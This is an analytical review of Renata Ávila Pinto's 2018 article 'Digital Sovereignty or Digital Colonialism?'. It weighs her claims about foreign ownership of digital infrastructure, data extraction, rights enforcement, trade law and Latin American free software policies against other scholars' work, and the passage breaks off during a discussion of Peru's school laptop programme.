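# Renata Ávila's 2018 Article on Digital Sovereignty and Digital Colonialism

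## The article, its author and its central claim

Renata Ávila Pinto's *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism?* (2018) is a thirteen-page article about who owns the technology that poorer countries rely on. Ávila, a human rights lawyer from Guatemala, argues that a few foreign companies, most of them American, own the networks, software and data that governments and daily life in much of the world now depend on. She calls this domination digital colonialism. She contrasts it with digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or community to control the technology and data it depends on. She argues that people's privacy and other rights will not be safe without digital sovereignty.

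The article appeared in July 2018 in issue 27 of *Sur*, the International Journal on Human Rights. Conectas, a Brazilian human rights organisation that dates its start to 2001 (*Our History*), has published the journal since 2004. *Sur* is free to read and draws its research mainly from the Global South (the poorer and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia, taken as a political group). It had more than 6,000 readers in over 100 countries, according to Conectas' *SUR Journal* (2017).

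Issue 27 included ten pieces on internet and democracy, which Conectas produced with the Brazilian research centre InternetLab and Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation. The contents list from Sur (2018) includes a case study of elections in Kenya and a piece on Jordanian opposition movements caught between their government and Facebook. Several contributors wrote about rumour, campaigning and hostile speech on the platforms, while Ávila Pinto wrote about who owns them. Conectas used her theme when it announced the issue in *Internet and democracy are the focus of the latest edition* (2018), asking whether an era of digital colonialism was about to begin.

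Ávila wrote the article in English. Fernando Sciré's Portuguese translation, *Soberania digital ou colonialismo digital?* (2018), is clearer in places. One English heading has "technological feuds", which most readers will take to mean quarrels. The Portuguese has *feudos*, or fiefs, which is surely what she means, since a page later she writes of companies locking people into "digital feudalism". She also calls the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a directive, which Sciré silently corrects to a regulation.

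### The author

When she wrote the article, Ávila Pinto worked with the Web Foundation, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, set up to defend the web as a public good. She advised the foundation on digital equality, and she and Berners-Lee led a campaign for human rights online in more than seventy-five countries. Earlier, as a lawyer in Guatemala, she had represented indigenous victims of genocide and other abuses, including the Nobel Peace Prize winner Rigoberta Menchú.

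Ávila writes as both a lawyer and a campaigner. A good part of the article reflects her legal background, covering constitutions, trade treaties and public purchasing rules. She presents no measurements of her own, and about half of the 41 notes cite news reports, so the strength of her argument depends on how well she connects cases that other people documented.

In 2021 she moved to the Open Knowledge Foundation, which develops open technology and campaigns for open knowledge systems. Open Knowledge Foundation (2021) announced her as chief executive from 4 October that year. She still held the post when she was listed as a speaker at re:publica, a conference in Berlin, in May 2026, and the foundation's team page, *We are everywhere*, still listed her first in late November 2026.

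### The setting, 2013 to 2018

According to her biography for re:publica, Ávila Pinto began writing about digital colonialism in 2013. In June of that year, newspapers began publishing secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency collected telephone and internet data on an enormous scale, partly through American technology companies. Ávila Pinto refers to these disclosures only as "recent revelations" and doesn't name Snowden in the main text.

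Two reports in her notes show why the affair looked different from Latin America. In September 2013 the *Guardian* covered the accusation that the NSA had spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. That accusation concerned Brazil's economy as much as its citizens' privacy, and "economic espionage" is among the article's keywords. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald described how the agency tampered with American-made internet routers, which gave countries that buy their equipment abroad reason to distrust it.

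Conectas, using figures from Internet World Stats, put the share of the world's people online at 5.4 per cent in 2000 and 54 per cent in 2017. Facebook, Google, SpaceX and the satellite company OneWeb were all working on ways to connect people who were still offline, including in places where no government or local investor could match their money or speed. Ávila Pinto sees these efforts as a competition for the new users' data.

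In March 2018, two months before *Sur* received Ávila Pinto's manuscript, the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had obtained some 50 million Facebook profiles. The news set off a long argument about whether personal data could swing a vote. Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and several other countries were holding elections that year. In its notice of the issue's launch event, *The role of the internet at election to be discussed* (2018), Conectas described unease in all of them about the influence of online networks on voters. For Ávila Pinto, the scandal confirmed that even the most powerful countries were open to a kind of interference she had already seen in Cuba and Argentina.

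### The age of the examples

The Cambridge Analytica scandal is one of very few events in the article that were recent in 2018. Fourteen of Ávila Pinto's 41 notes give an access date of 18 January 2016. A fifteenth gives 18 January 2015, which must be a misprint, because the report it cites came out that March. Another 22 give 20 June 2018, but most of these also cite material from 2015 or earlier. The only news stories in the notes from after January 2016 are those on Cambridge Analytica and the 2017 Catalan independence crisis. Ávila Pinto most likely drafted much of the text around the beginning of 2016 and updated it for publication.

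This affects how to read words such as "recent" and "now". The *Financial Times* reported the "recent" attack on Ukraine's power grid in January 2016. Ávila says Russia "recently" announced a plan to move to free software, and her source is a report from June 2015. Her account of the race to connect the offline world relies on a magazine's preview of 2016.

Ávila Pinto attributes new legal restrictions on poorer countries to three trade agreements: the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership and the Trade in Services Agreement. She expects these restrictions to grow, with "little possibility of reversal". By July 2018, however, the United States had pulled out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the eleven remaining countries had signed a revised version, and talks on the other two agreements had stalled. Trade law may still restrict small countries in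 the way she describes, but what happened to these three agreements is poor evidence that the restrictions could only grow.

Some dates are wrong. Ávila writes that India has required open-source software in government since 2005, but her note cites a March 2015 report on the new requirement. She also writes that Microsoft announced in April 2008 that it would stop security updates for Windows XP, and that this left thousands of state systems exposed; Microsoft kept supplying those updates until April 2014. Neither error weakens the argument much, but anyone reusing the examples should check them first.

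### The central claim

Ávila Pinto argues that a small number of agencies and companies, mainly in the United States, hold both the power to watch people and the data that watching produces. Her article opens with the account of privacy and security she finds most often in the media, a "simplistic analysis" that she says leaves out this concentration. In that account, states spy on people at home and abroad as far as their technology allows, while companies collect data only to improve their products. Scandals like Cambridge Analytica are exceptions, and the public accepts surveillance in return for free services. She argues that a government outside the United States may pass good privacy rules and still struggle to enforce them, because the systems in which the violations occur belong to someone else and are subject to another country's law. She therefore calls regaining control and ownership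 of the main information and communications infrastructure "the only possible first step" towards ending mass violations of privacy.

Ávila Pinto makes two claims here, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first, that surveillance power is concentrated, is a factual claim that one can check by looking at who owns what and where. The second, that control of infrastructure must come before the protection of rights, is a causal claim, and the word "only" makes it a very strong one. The GDPR is the obvious test of the second claim, because it places duties on foreign companies that handle Europeans' data whether or not Europe owns the servers. Ávila Pinto grants that rules in Europe are "slightly improving" but regards the law as a patch on a broken system. She would start with ownership, but she does not claim it would be enough, and she also asks for changes in law, education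 and public spending.

### Her terms

Ávila never formally defines digital colonialism, but she writes about it with more certainty as the article goes on. In the title and abstract she poses it as a question. At the end of the first part she describes a situation of "digital domination, close to colonialism", and in the last sentence she treats it as an established fact that the right policies "will defeat". She bases the comparison on foreign ownership, the extraction of data as a raw material, and technology that carries its makers' values into other people's societies. She does not discuss where the comparison might fail, for example that the older colonialism came with armies and settlers. She was not alone in using the word. *Resisting Digital Colonialism*, an article in the Indian outlet NewsClick that introduces her as a senior adviser at the Web Foundation, describes a number of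 analysts from the Global South asking whether technology corporations were building a new form of imperialism.

Ávila Pinto uses "digital sovereignty" just as loosely. International law attaches sovereignty to states, but she extends it to communities, and quotes a Māori writer on the need for indigenous peoples to have their own technology policy. She also uses "technology sovereignty" with the same meaning and "technological autonomy" with a similar one. This broad usage fits her call for solutions at "regional, national, and community" level, but it leaves open who should have control when a state and a community within it disagree.

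The Global South is a political grouping rather than a geographic one. Ávila uses the term sparingly and more often writes of "developing" and "middle-income" countries. She does not confine the problem to these countries, and some of her cases concern citizens of the European Union who found they had no remedy against a decision to cut off a service.

Free software is software that anyone may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to liberty, not price. The owner of proprietary software, by contrast, controls the code and decides who may use it, on what terms, and how long it will receive fixes. A government that runs free software can inspect the code for hidden weaknesses and hire local programmers to fix it, and no vendor can withdraw its right to use the program. Ávila Pinto treats "open source" as roughly the same thing, as many people do, although the free software movement stresses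 users' freedom, while open-source advocates usually stress a practical way of developing programs.

### How the article proceeds

The main text takes up about nine of the thirteen pages; the rest is the abstract, the notes and a biography. The first part, "Defining the problem", fills more than half of the main text. In it, Ávila Pinto describes what rich countries and their companies have that others lack: technical and human resources, a legal order that favours them, and capital for experiments. She then discusses the drive to connect the offline population and governments' dependence on foreign suppliers. She mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, mainly as something that users' data feeds, but covered it much more fully in later work.

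The second part, "Exploring spaces of resistance and technology sovereignty", is about half as long. It begins with the laws and decrees by which several Latin American governments, starting with Brazil and Venezuela in 2004, moved their administrations towards free software. Ávila then proposes some large changes, such as constitutional amendments and a state-funded strategy with school curricula that look fifty years ahead, and some modest ones, such as open standards for whatever the state buys.

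In her conclusion, which is less than a page long, Ávila asks political leaders, especially those who already campaign for equality and social justice, to see the danger in turning more and more of digital life into a commodity. She ends by arguing that communities, including linguistic ones, should build their own technology and carry their cultures into it, and that policy should follow the logic of the digital commons, meaning software, data and knowledge that a community, rather than a private owner, maintains and shares.

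## Digital colonialism: the argument about infrastructure and data

Ávila Pinto bases the phrase "close to colonialism" on four premises spread over the first half of the article. The first is that a few firms, most of them under American law, own the cables, satellites, servers, data centres, devices and basic software on which digital services run. The second is that poorer countries lack the means to build their own infrastructure. The third is that companies connect people who are still offline in order to collect their data. The fourth is that a country that depends on foreign suppliers gives outsiders a way to watch it, influence it or cut it off. Her evidence is uneven, and some of her examples support a different point from the one she draws.

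### Who owns the infrastructure

She writes that most of what people need to get online falls under California's jurisdiction, and that most of the companies and their capital are American. Jurisdiction matters to her as much as ownership, because American authorities can order an American company to hand over data or stop serving a customer, and a foreign government that relies on the company has no say. She worries about a suspension of service that would be "lawful but illegitimate", presumably meaning legal where the company is based but without authority in the country that loses the service.

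Ávila gives no ownership figures, and "California" is too simple a description of where the owners are based. OneWeb, one of the four companies she names in the race to connect the offline world, was in New Jersey. She also groups together parts of the infrastructure that have different owners. Her description fits operating systems, search engines, social networks and cloud services well, but it fits mobile networks less well because national or regional operators run most of them, often with Chinese or European equipment. In *Digital colonialism* (2019), the sociologist Michael Kwet makes a similar case in a more orderly way. Using South Africa as an example, he separates software, hardware and network connectivity, and argues that control of these lets American multinationals collect rent (payment for the use of what they own) as well as data.

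A narrower claim would be enough for Ávila Pinto's argument. Several things that a modern government can hardly do without have few realistic suppliers, most of which are subject to American law.

### What poorer countries lack

By her account the leading countries and companies have three things that most developing countries, and even middle-income ones, do without:

1. Resources, by which she means cables, servers and data, and also the most advanced technicians and research institutions.
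2. A legal order that suits them. Trade rules expose small countries to lawsuits if they favour domestic suppliers, and patent and copyright law limits the sharing of knowledge.
3. Capital for experiments, whether from public funds, venture investors or partnerships between the two.

These shortages make one another worse. A country with no money for research loses its engineers, and its government then has to buy abroad. Ben Guirat and Mühlberg (2025) mention this brain drain when they restate her list in *Resistance Technologies*. According to *Digital Colonialism & the Internet as a tool of Cultural Hegemony*, an activist text by Knowledge Commons, foreigners file more than 90 per cent of applications to register intellectual property in Africa. Ávila also objects that today's dominant companies grew with subsidies from a government that also dominated the rules of international trade,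 and that those rules now discourage other governments from subsidising their own companies.

Ávila overstates her case when she warns of "absolute technological dependence", since she later reports that several Latin American countries had enough skilled people to write part of the software they needed, and even exported some. China is a bigger problem for her argument, because it was poor not long ago and she now counts it among the contenders. Ben Guirat and Mühlberg treat China as the only exception in the Global South and think competing with American firms is practically impossible for most other countries there. They also doubt that competing is wise, because a country trying to match Silicon Valley is likely to build the same tools with the same flaws. China shows that a country can overcome all three shortages, but it had more than a billion potential users and a state willing to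 keep foreign platforms out. Guatemala has no such market to offer its own companies.

### Connection in exchange for data

According to Ávila Pinto, a company often bundles internet access with a device, software and a small set of websites, so new users' first experience of the internet is the company's version of it. They accept a long private contract that gives the company full access to their data, usually in a country with little or no data protection law. Where the law requires every SIM card to be registered under a name, the data are easier to trace to a person. The company uses the data to sell advertising and can also use them to train AI systems, since user data are "the basic raw material" of machine learning.

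Ávila also objects to the devices. One Laptop Per Child, an earlier programme that supplied cheap laptops to schoolchildren, aimed for poor children to learn to write code and even build hardware. A phone that opens only a few preinstalled sites gives its owner little chance to make anything.

Ávila cites no source for what the contracts contain, and she infers the companies' motive from how they make money. Her argument can be at least partly checked against Free Basics, a Facebook programme that let people open certain websites without paying for mobile data, known as zero-rating. Toussaint Nothias, a communication researcher interviewed in NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, needed months of testing with a VPN, software that makes a computer appear to be in another country, to find out where Facebook had launched it. He also points to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported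 on in 2022. Because of technical faults, people in poor countries who had been promised free access were paying a total of about $7.8 million a month in the year from July 2020.

All this supports Ávila's complaint that users and governments have little idea what they are getting. It is weaker evidence of motive, because a company that bills poor people by mistake is careless but may or may not want their data.

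India ruled against Free Basics in 2016, and Facebook was forced to cancel it there, according to Kwet (2019) in *Viewpoint*. Ávila Pinto doesn't mention the case, though it came two years before her article and complicates her statement that such programmes leave the state little choice. India could refuse and still be a market Facebook wanted, but a small country would take a bigger risk by refusing.

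The phrase "raw material" is misleading because, as Arun (2025) explains in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, data have no raw form. Someone decides what to record and how to categorize people, and those decisions can do harm before anyone trains a model. Arun, a legal scholar at Yale, thinks the harm is more like rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers than like stealing land or oil. If that is right, paying people for their data would leave much of the harm in place.

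### What dependence allows

Surveillance is the most credible of the dangers Ávila Pinto describes. She writes that several governments keep all their communications in foreign data centres, under foreign law. The Snowden documents had already shown that American agencies collected data through American companies.

Ávila's evidence on political influence is weaker. In Argentina, the Silicon Valley investor Y Combinator funded a new opposition party. In Cuba, the US government secretly created ZunZuneo, a service resembling Twitter, to stir up unrest. Her third example is Cambridge Analytica. All three are attempts to interfere, but she offers no evidence that they worked. The Argentine party has since lost its registration, and the *Guardian* report she cites on Cambridge Analytica is about the harvesting of Facebook profiles and doesn't show that the company changed how people voted. Her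 conclusion that even powerful countries are exposed is fair only if she means exposed to attempts.

She gave a better example in an interview for Mozilla's 2018 Internet Health Report. At the end of 2017, Facebook experimented with its news feed in Sri Lanka, Bolivia, Slovakia, Serbia, Guatemala and Cambodia without asking users, and visits to the pages of publications and organisations there dropped immediately. This product test changed what people in six countries read, and the example doesn't depend on a plot or a theory about how voters make up their minds.

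Ávila Pinto uses WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, to show that companies can cut off a customer. Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Western Union and PayPal all blocked payments to it, and she takes this as proof that commercial firms give way to political pressure. She adds that even citizens of the European Union often have no remedy in such cases. The example is good but limited, because WikiLeaks was a single organisation and she extends the point to whole governments by analogy. Cuba would have been a better example, since the American embargo restricted its access to software licences and security updates, which is one reason it developed its own operating system, Nova. She mentions this only later, as a story about resistance.

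Windows XP is an example of a more mundane kind of dependence. Ávila writes that when the security updates stopped, the border entry system of an unnamed Latin American country was among those at risk, and the problem lasted for months. Similar gaps in a physical border would have led to a congressional inquiry. The correct date for the end of the updates is April 2014, when Windows XP was more than twelve years old, so a government still using it to run its border had also neglected its own maintenance. Her point still holds, because only Microsoft had the right to repair the code. With free software, the government could have hired someone else to repair it.

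Two more of her examples have little to do with foreign ownership. She cites the hacking of senior officials' accounts in Latin America, but her source, an investigation by the research group Citizen Lab, describes a South American attacker. She also cites the Catalan independence crisis of 2017, when Spain blocked websites about the referendum. A country that owned every cable and server on its territory could still be hacked from a neighboring country, and its government could still block its citizens' access to websites.

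### Who should own the data

Ávila Pinto argues that a handful of companies should not control the world's data, but she never says who should. In the article, she asks for "control and ownership" of infrastructure, which is different from ownership of data, since a state could own a data centre without settling who owns its contents. In the Internet Health Report, she calls for a reinvented "knowledge and data commons" and for publicly funded AI. That suggests shared ownership, though she gives no rules about who may join, refuse or sell.

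Suppose a foreign company wants a country's hospital records. If each patient owns their own records, the company can buy them cheaply from the poor, one person at a time. If the state owns them, it can forbid the sale or charge a high price, but it can also read them. If a community owns them, it can bargain for everyone, including members who would have refused.

*When Data Protection Fails to Protect* (2026) describes a further weakness of individual rights, as seen in Bangladesh. The country's data protection framework assumes a single rights holder who can prove their identity and a regulator with ample capacity. In practice, people often access and share data through others, which the framework barely accounts for. State ownership is hard to reconcile with Ávila's own remark that governments in middle-income countries enlist companies to suppress speech.

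Community ownership fits her politics best. Arun mentions an encouraging example, Hiku Media, a project through which Māori people record and preserve their language on their own terms. But speakers of a language already know that they belong together, and it is much harder to say which community owns the location records of a million phones.

### Rival definitions

Ávila's article does not define "digital colonialism", but the Internet Health Report asked her what she meant by it. She described a "quasi-imperial power" that a vastly dominant force exercises over a great many people without their explicit consent, through rules, designs, languages, cultures and belief systems. She compared technology empires' control of data and computing power to older empires' control of trade routes, railways and precious metals.

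The term "digital colonialism" was already in use. The interview's reading list includes a 2016 talk at re:publica and a 2017 *Guardian* article on Facebook's free internet service, both with the term in their titles. In *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, Nothias (2025) argues that digital rights activists from the Global South spent a decade developing and spreading the idea, and that this helps explain why scholars in separate fields arrived at such similar terms at about the same time. Ávila fits that history well, since her article uses the language of a campaign, which academics later tried to make exact.

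Kwet sees the United States as the colonial power, working through its companies. *Der Digitale Kapitalismus auf dem Weg in den Globalen Süden* quotes Kwet's definition of digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. Kwet is less cautious than Ávila, who put a question mark in her title. In a passage that jboy quotes in *Digital colonialism*, Kwet warns that digital colonialism may become as great a threat to the Global South as classic colonialism once was.

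Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, prefer the term "data colonialism" and use it to mean something different. They argue that collecting data is itself the colonial act, because a company that turns part of someone's life into data for profit appropriates a resource, much as Europeans once appropriated land. In their view, this can happen to anyone anywhere, and power has two centres, China and the West. They criticise Kwet for saying little about China, and argue that what he describes could just as well be called global surveillance capitalism in a setting shaped by older empires.

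The definitions lead to different remedies. If a Brazilian company replaced Facebook in Brazil and collected the same data for the same purpose, the colonialism would end, or at least shrink, under Kwet's definition. Under Couldry and Mejias's, nothing important would change except the owner. Ávila Pinto seems to combine the two definitions. Her complaint about foreign ownership is close to Kwet's, but her complaint about "data extractivism" would apply to the Brazilian company too. She partly resolves this tension by asking for technology with different values as well as different owners.

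### Whether the word fits

*Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes colonialism in the ordinary sense as one political power dominating another land and its peoples through settlement, military strength and economic control, in order to take their resources. Ávila's account lacks much of this, since it includes a good deal of economic control but not settlement or military force. Couldry and Mejias report that Segura and Waisbord think the word "colonialism" therefore doesn't apply and prefer the term "data extractivism".

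Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial methods always varied, but a small group's claim to the world's resources stayed the same. As colonial societies developed, other means, including law and supposedly scientific record-keeping, replaced physical violence. Couldry and Mejias concede that violence plays a smaller part today and that digital colonialism may disrupt people's lives less.

Others point out that companies have colonised before. In the Berkman Klein Center's *ai raj* (2025), the political scientist Allison Stanger compares today's technology firms with the British East India Company, which gradually took over the Indian subcontinent. The comparison counters the idea that only states can colonise, but it is less helpful in discussing force, because the East India Company had its own army. According to The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, most scholars came to see such company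 rule as an early phase of imperialism, which was mostly a state project even though traders often arrived before the state took control.

Another objection is that people like these services and benefit from them. When the Internet Health Report put this to Ávila, she answered that the relationship erodes basic rights and offers "few benefits in return". That is hard to believe of a service that lets a family talk across a border for almost nothing. In her next, more careful answer, she said that many people in Guatemala have no other way to get information from beyond their villages, and that if well-connected campaigners drive out free services, those people may end up with nothing, at least for a while. She called this an ethical dilemma and did not resolve it, though she doubted that a few websites amount to real connectivity. People can benefit from a service and still have no say in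 how it is run, and her case is more convincing when she focuses on that lack of say than when she plays down the benefit.

Local governments also play a part. They buy the software, license the networks and sometimes ask the platforms to remove content. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, as Couldry and Mejias relate, warned against treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial, because this casts formerly colonised countries as victims with no power to act. Such an account leaves out decisions like India's refusal of Free Basics. Ávila Pinto would answer that these governments have very few options, because purchasing rules favour the cheapest offer and few companies anywhere can meet the requirements. Historical empires also relied on agreements signed by local rulers, so a signed agreement doesn't rule out domination. But where governments have agreed, the degree of domination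 has to be established country by country, which she does not attempt.

Ávila's evidence therefore supports about as much as "close to colonialism", but she claims more in the article's confident last sentence. Imperialism may be the more accurate comparison, since an empire can dominate a country without settling it. Arun suggests "corporate imperialism", partly to draw attention to the laws that companies lobby for around the world and then rely on. Ávila's own definition, which includes the phrase "quasi-imperial power", is closer to Arun's term than to the title of her article.

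## Digital sovereignty: the argument about rights and state capacity

For Ávila Pinto, rights are the main reason to care who owns the infrastructure. She never sets out her reasoning in order, but her remarks across the article add up to this argument:

1. A right protects people only if some authority can enforce it and give victims a remedy.
2. For most people, that authority is their own state.
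3. A state cannot enforce rights on systems that it neither controls nor can replace.
4. Most states in the Global South depend on such systems, so they cannot protect their citizens' rights until they gain digital sovereignty.

She supports the third step by arguing that infrastructure supplied by someone else is hard to make more private, because its designers often had in mind countries where mass surveillance is normal. The words "nor can replace" matter because a government that could move its tax records to another supplier within a month has leverage over its present one, even if it owns nothing. Ávila Pinto writes mostly about ownership, but many of her complaints are about a lack of alternative suppliers.

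The second step is weaker than it looks, because sometimes the state at home is violating a right and the authority that can enforce it is abroad. In 1999 Rigoberta Menchú, whom Ávila later represented as a lawyer, filed a complaint in a Spanish court accusing Guatemala's former rulers of genocide.

### Whether control is necessary

The European Union owns few of the platforms its citizens use, but it regulates them through the GDPR and other laws. The Digital Services Act covers online content, and the Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers". Barbosa, Herlo and Joost (2024), in *Soberania Digital entre os perigos das agendas hegemônicas*, note that most of these gatekeepers are American and some are Chinese.

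In May 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending Europeans' Facebook data to the United States, where American agencies could access it. This is very close to the violation Ávila Pinto had in mind, and the regulator did not need its own servers to act against it. Two months later, though, the European Commission approved a new data-transfer arrangement with the United States, so the data kept going there despite the fine.

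European rules have force because Meta wants some 450 million fairly rich customers. Guatemala has about 18 million people, most of them much poorer. Ávila takes up this difference in *Por una transición digital incluyente y justa, desde Latinoamérica al mundo* (2022), a later paper for Fundación Carolina, a Spanish foundation, and Oxfam Intermón. She writes that Latin American countries that adopted European standards of protection did so at a high price, because they had neither an integrated market nor the money for the highly trained institutions such laws require.

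So a state needs bargaining power, and owning the infrastructure is only one way to get it. Ávila's phrase "the only possible first step" is too strong, but a small, poor country can't simply copy the EU either. In the same paper, she calls it "undeniably colonial" that the European Commission decides alone whether another country's privacy law is good enough. That is harsh, because any government that wants to protect its citizens' data abroad has to judge foreign law, and she wants Latin American governments to be able to protect their own citizens' data.

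### Whether control is enough

Ávila Pinto opens her article with a maxim from Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor who studies corporate surveillance: if people can use a digital application for surveillance and control, they will. The maxim also applies to state-owned networks.

Three of the governments Ávila cites as models are awkward examples for this argument. She mentions Russia for its plan to move to free software ahead of sanctions, Cuba for its Nova operating system, which she writes was built partly "to control their own systems", and Venezuela for its 2004 free software decree and its school computers. She acknowledges that states can do harm, mentioning domestic spying at the start and later describing governments that enlist companies to suppress speech, but she doesn't discuss how any of these three treats its critics online.

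Cuba, Venezuela and Russia have bad recent records on internet freedom. Freedom House, an American organisation that has long relied on US government money, scores countries out of 100. Cuba scored 19, including 5 of the 40 points for users' rights, according to *Cuba's Internet Freedom Decline* (Flores, 2026). Venezuela scored 26, and *Freedom House mantiene a Venezuela entre los países "menos libres"* (Iglesias, 2026) describes continued blocking of sites and digital persecution. In Russia, according to Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), Vladimir Putin tightened his control over internet providers so that state-approved websites would stay available while the authorities cut other connections.

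None of this proves that technological independence causes repression. Cuba's government controlled the press long before it had its own operating system. Freedom House also found strong improvements in countries that had ousted repressive leaders, which suggests that who governs matters a great deal. But Putin could not have kept approved sites running through a shutdown without control over the providers.

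Democracies are tempted too. In an interview for the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 9*, Sergio Amadeu, who coordinated the Brazilian federal government's first free software committee, describes an app that teachers in the state of Paraná have to use to photograph their pupils and record attendance using facial recognition.

Buying foreign surveillance technology can also increase both a government's power over its citizens and its dependence on foreigners. Bulelani Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (2025) reports that sixteen African governments use surveillance technology from the Chinese company Huawei. The paper examines Nairobi's system, which includes facial recognition cameras, proprietary software and cloud storage. Officials bought the system to strengthen the state, but Jili argues that the state may have given away some of its sovereignty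 by handing part of its policing to a foreign company. Jili also argues that when such systems fail to reduce crime, officials tend to ask for more of them.

Ávila Pinto's partial answer is that sovereignty should belong to communities as well as states. If code is public, outsiders can check it for hidden surveillance, and a network run by its users has no single owner for a government to pressure. She comes closest to addressing the problem when she quotes the Indian scholar Sunil Abraham, who foresees hackers using free software to resist the law in a battle with the state over sovereignty.

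Others have developed this side of the idea. Barbosa and colleagues describe Brazil's Homeless Workers' Movement, which campaigns for "popular digital sovereignty", and community networks whose members build their own internet connections. They admit that such alternatives are hard to scale up and end up relying on public policy. Grohmann, Burity and Vilarins (2025), in *Soberanía popular y autonomía*, distinguish popular sovereignty from autonomy because the two traditions view the state differently. They also report a proposal by Cecilia Rikap and others to use cross-border cooperation to check abuses by individual governments.

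Ávila Pinto wants communities to make their own technology and content, but she also wants constitutions to guarantee the state's control of critical infrastructure. Even a village that runs its own network may depend on a cable to the rest of the world that the interior ministry can switch off. She hopes for human rights standards "embedded in protocols", but says nothing about warrants, independent regulators or courts that could stop the ministry from cutting the connection.

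### Trade law

Ávila Pinto writes that trade law discourages poorer states from favouring local suppliers, and that some new agreements also treat strict privacy laws as barriers to trade. She thinks, however, that human rights law ranks above any other.

The three agreements she expected to make this worse never took effect in the form she feared. The revised Trans-Pacific Partnership came into force in December 2018, but its members had suspended many of the intellectual property rules that the United States had wanted, including longer copyright terms. The European Union declared its negotiating mandate for the transatlantic agreement obsolete in 2019. Talks on the services agreement stopped in 2016 without a deal.

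The digital clauses have been much more successful than the treaties. The revised Trans-Pacific agreement kept its rules on data flows and source code. Ávila finds similar commitments in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile signed with New Zealand and Singapore. She says these commitments require Mexico and Chile to let data cross their borders freely, treat foreign digital products no worse than their own, and let companies keep their computers abroad. She also warns about clauses that stop governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of doing business, because regulators may need the code to find discrimination or security flaws.

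Ávila correctly predicted the direction of trade law but misidentified the treaties that would change it. However, the digital chapters of the Trans-Pacific and North American agreements don't apply to government purchasing, so a ministry can still ask for open code when it orders software, unless the separate purchasing rules forbid it.

Those rules vary considerably between countries. The Central American countries accepted strict intellectual property rules in their agreements with the United States and the European Union. Mercosur, the South American bloc, got looser rules from the European Union. Ávila considers the treaties the hardest obstacle to change. She writes that governments favouring local suppliers face disputes worth millions, but she gives no example.

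### Her remedies

Ávila Pinto makes six main proposals in the 2018 article:

- **Constitutional limits on treaties.** The executive should not be able to make international commitments that strip the government of its ability to enforce rights at home. Countries should also keep the power to regulate new technologies.
- **State control of critical infrastructure.** Constitutions should guarantee it, along with control of "key positions" in important industries.
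- **A long-term strategy paid for by the state.** It should include heavy investment in research, local experiments and social uses of technology.
- **New curricula.** These should train the people a country will need over the next fifty years.
- **Exchange within the Global South.** Governments could encourage and fund the sharing of skills, information and research.
- **Open standards and free software.** The state should require them, together with open hardware and transparent algorithms, at least in its own purchases and practices.

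She offers the last of these as something to do "in the meantime", and cites Bolivia, which took advice from Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement. The other proposals would take years, and she does not estimate what any of them would cost.

The limit on treaties also has a legal weakness, because under international law a country can't use its constitution to escape a treaty it has already joined. An amendment would protect a country that had signed few treaties, but it would come late for Guatemala. The phrase "key positions" is also unclear. Ávila's note cites reports of American spying on French ministers and Germany's chancellor, so she may mean officials whose communications need protection.

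### What happened to the free software policies

Several Latin American countries had already tried the most modest of these proposals. Ávila Pinto cites a Brazilian law and a Venezuelan decree of 2004, an Ecuadorian decree of 2008, and a Uruguayan law and a Bolivian decree of 2013.

Ávila seems to be wrong about Brazil. In an interview with the Institute of Network Cultures, Amadeu says he pushed for a presidential decree on free software in the federal administration but failed because it displeased part of the government, including two ministers. Officials could therefore follow or ignore the policy. It may still have saved money. Ávila, citing Amadeu's earlier work, puts the licence savings at €752 million a year in 2006, but the figure is large and comes from the man who ran the programme, so it may not be reliable.

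Elections undid most of these policies, and Ávila's 2022 paper describes a region where programmes rarely survive a change of government. During the 2010s, new leaders turned to Silicon Valley. Argentina's government adopted a Facebook product for communication among public employees in 2016, and El Salvador gave Google the whole digital platform for its state schools. Citing figures from the security company Kaspersky, Ávila says that fewer than 10 per cent of government operating systems in the region ran on free software in 2020. Venezuela's school computer programme was still running in 2022, but the same party had stayed in power there. She gives no adoption figures for Ecuador, Uruguay or Bolivia, so their laws show what legislators wanted but are weak evidence of what government offices used.

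Technology has also changed. Amadeu points out that people can hardly change the software on a phone, and that governments have moved their systems to other people's data centres. Amazon's cloud runs mostly on Linux, the best-known free operating system, and Google built Android on it, but the companies still control the service. This is a serious problem for free software as a remedy, because it was designed around programs that a ministry installed on its own machines. Amadeu now wants public infrastructure alongside free software, built up gradually because nothing can immediately replace the big suppliers.

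The original complaint persists, however. Njaaga (2026), in *World Bank*, reports that the bank has warned that African countries rely heavily on imported proprietary software and find it hard to leave their vendors.

### Laptops for schoolchildren

Uruguay's Plan Ceibal is the success story in both of Ávila's texts. From 2007 the government gave every schoolchild and teacher a laptop with free software, and paid for teaching materials and training. Ávila cites research by Díaz, Dodel and Meneses, published in 2022, which found that over fifteen years the plan reduced digital inequality in the poorest homes and benefited other members of the household. The research focused largely on household access to technology, so it is good evidence that poor families got computers but weaker evidence that Uruguay became less dependent on foreign technology.

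Peru provides much better evidence on learning. Its government gave rural pupils the XO, a cheap laptop designed for One Laptop per Child, and researchers could study the programme as a randomised trial. The first evaluation found no effect on academic achievement or enrolment after fifteen months. VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* describes a ten-year follow-up with a new sample of students.

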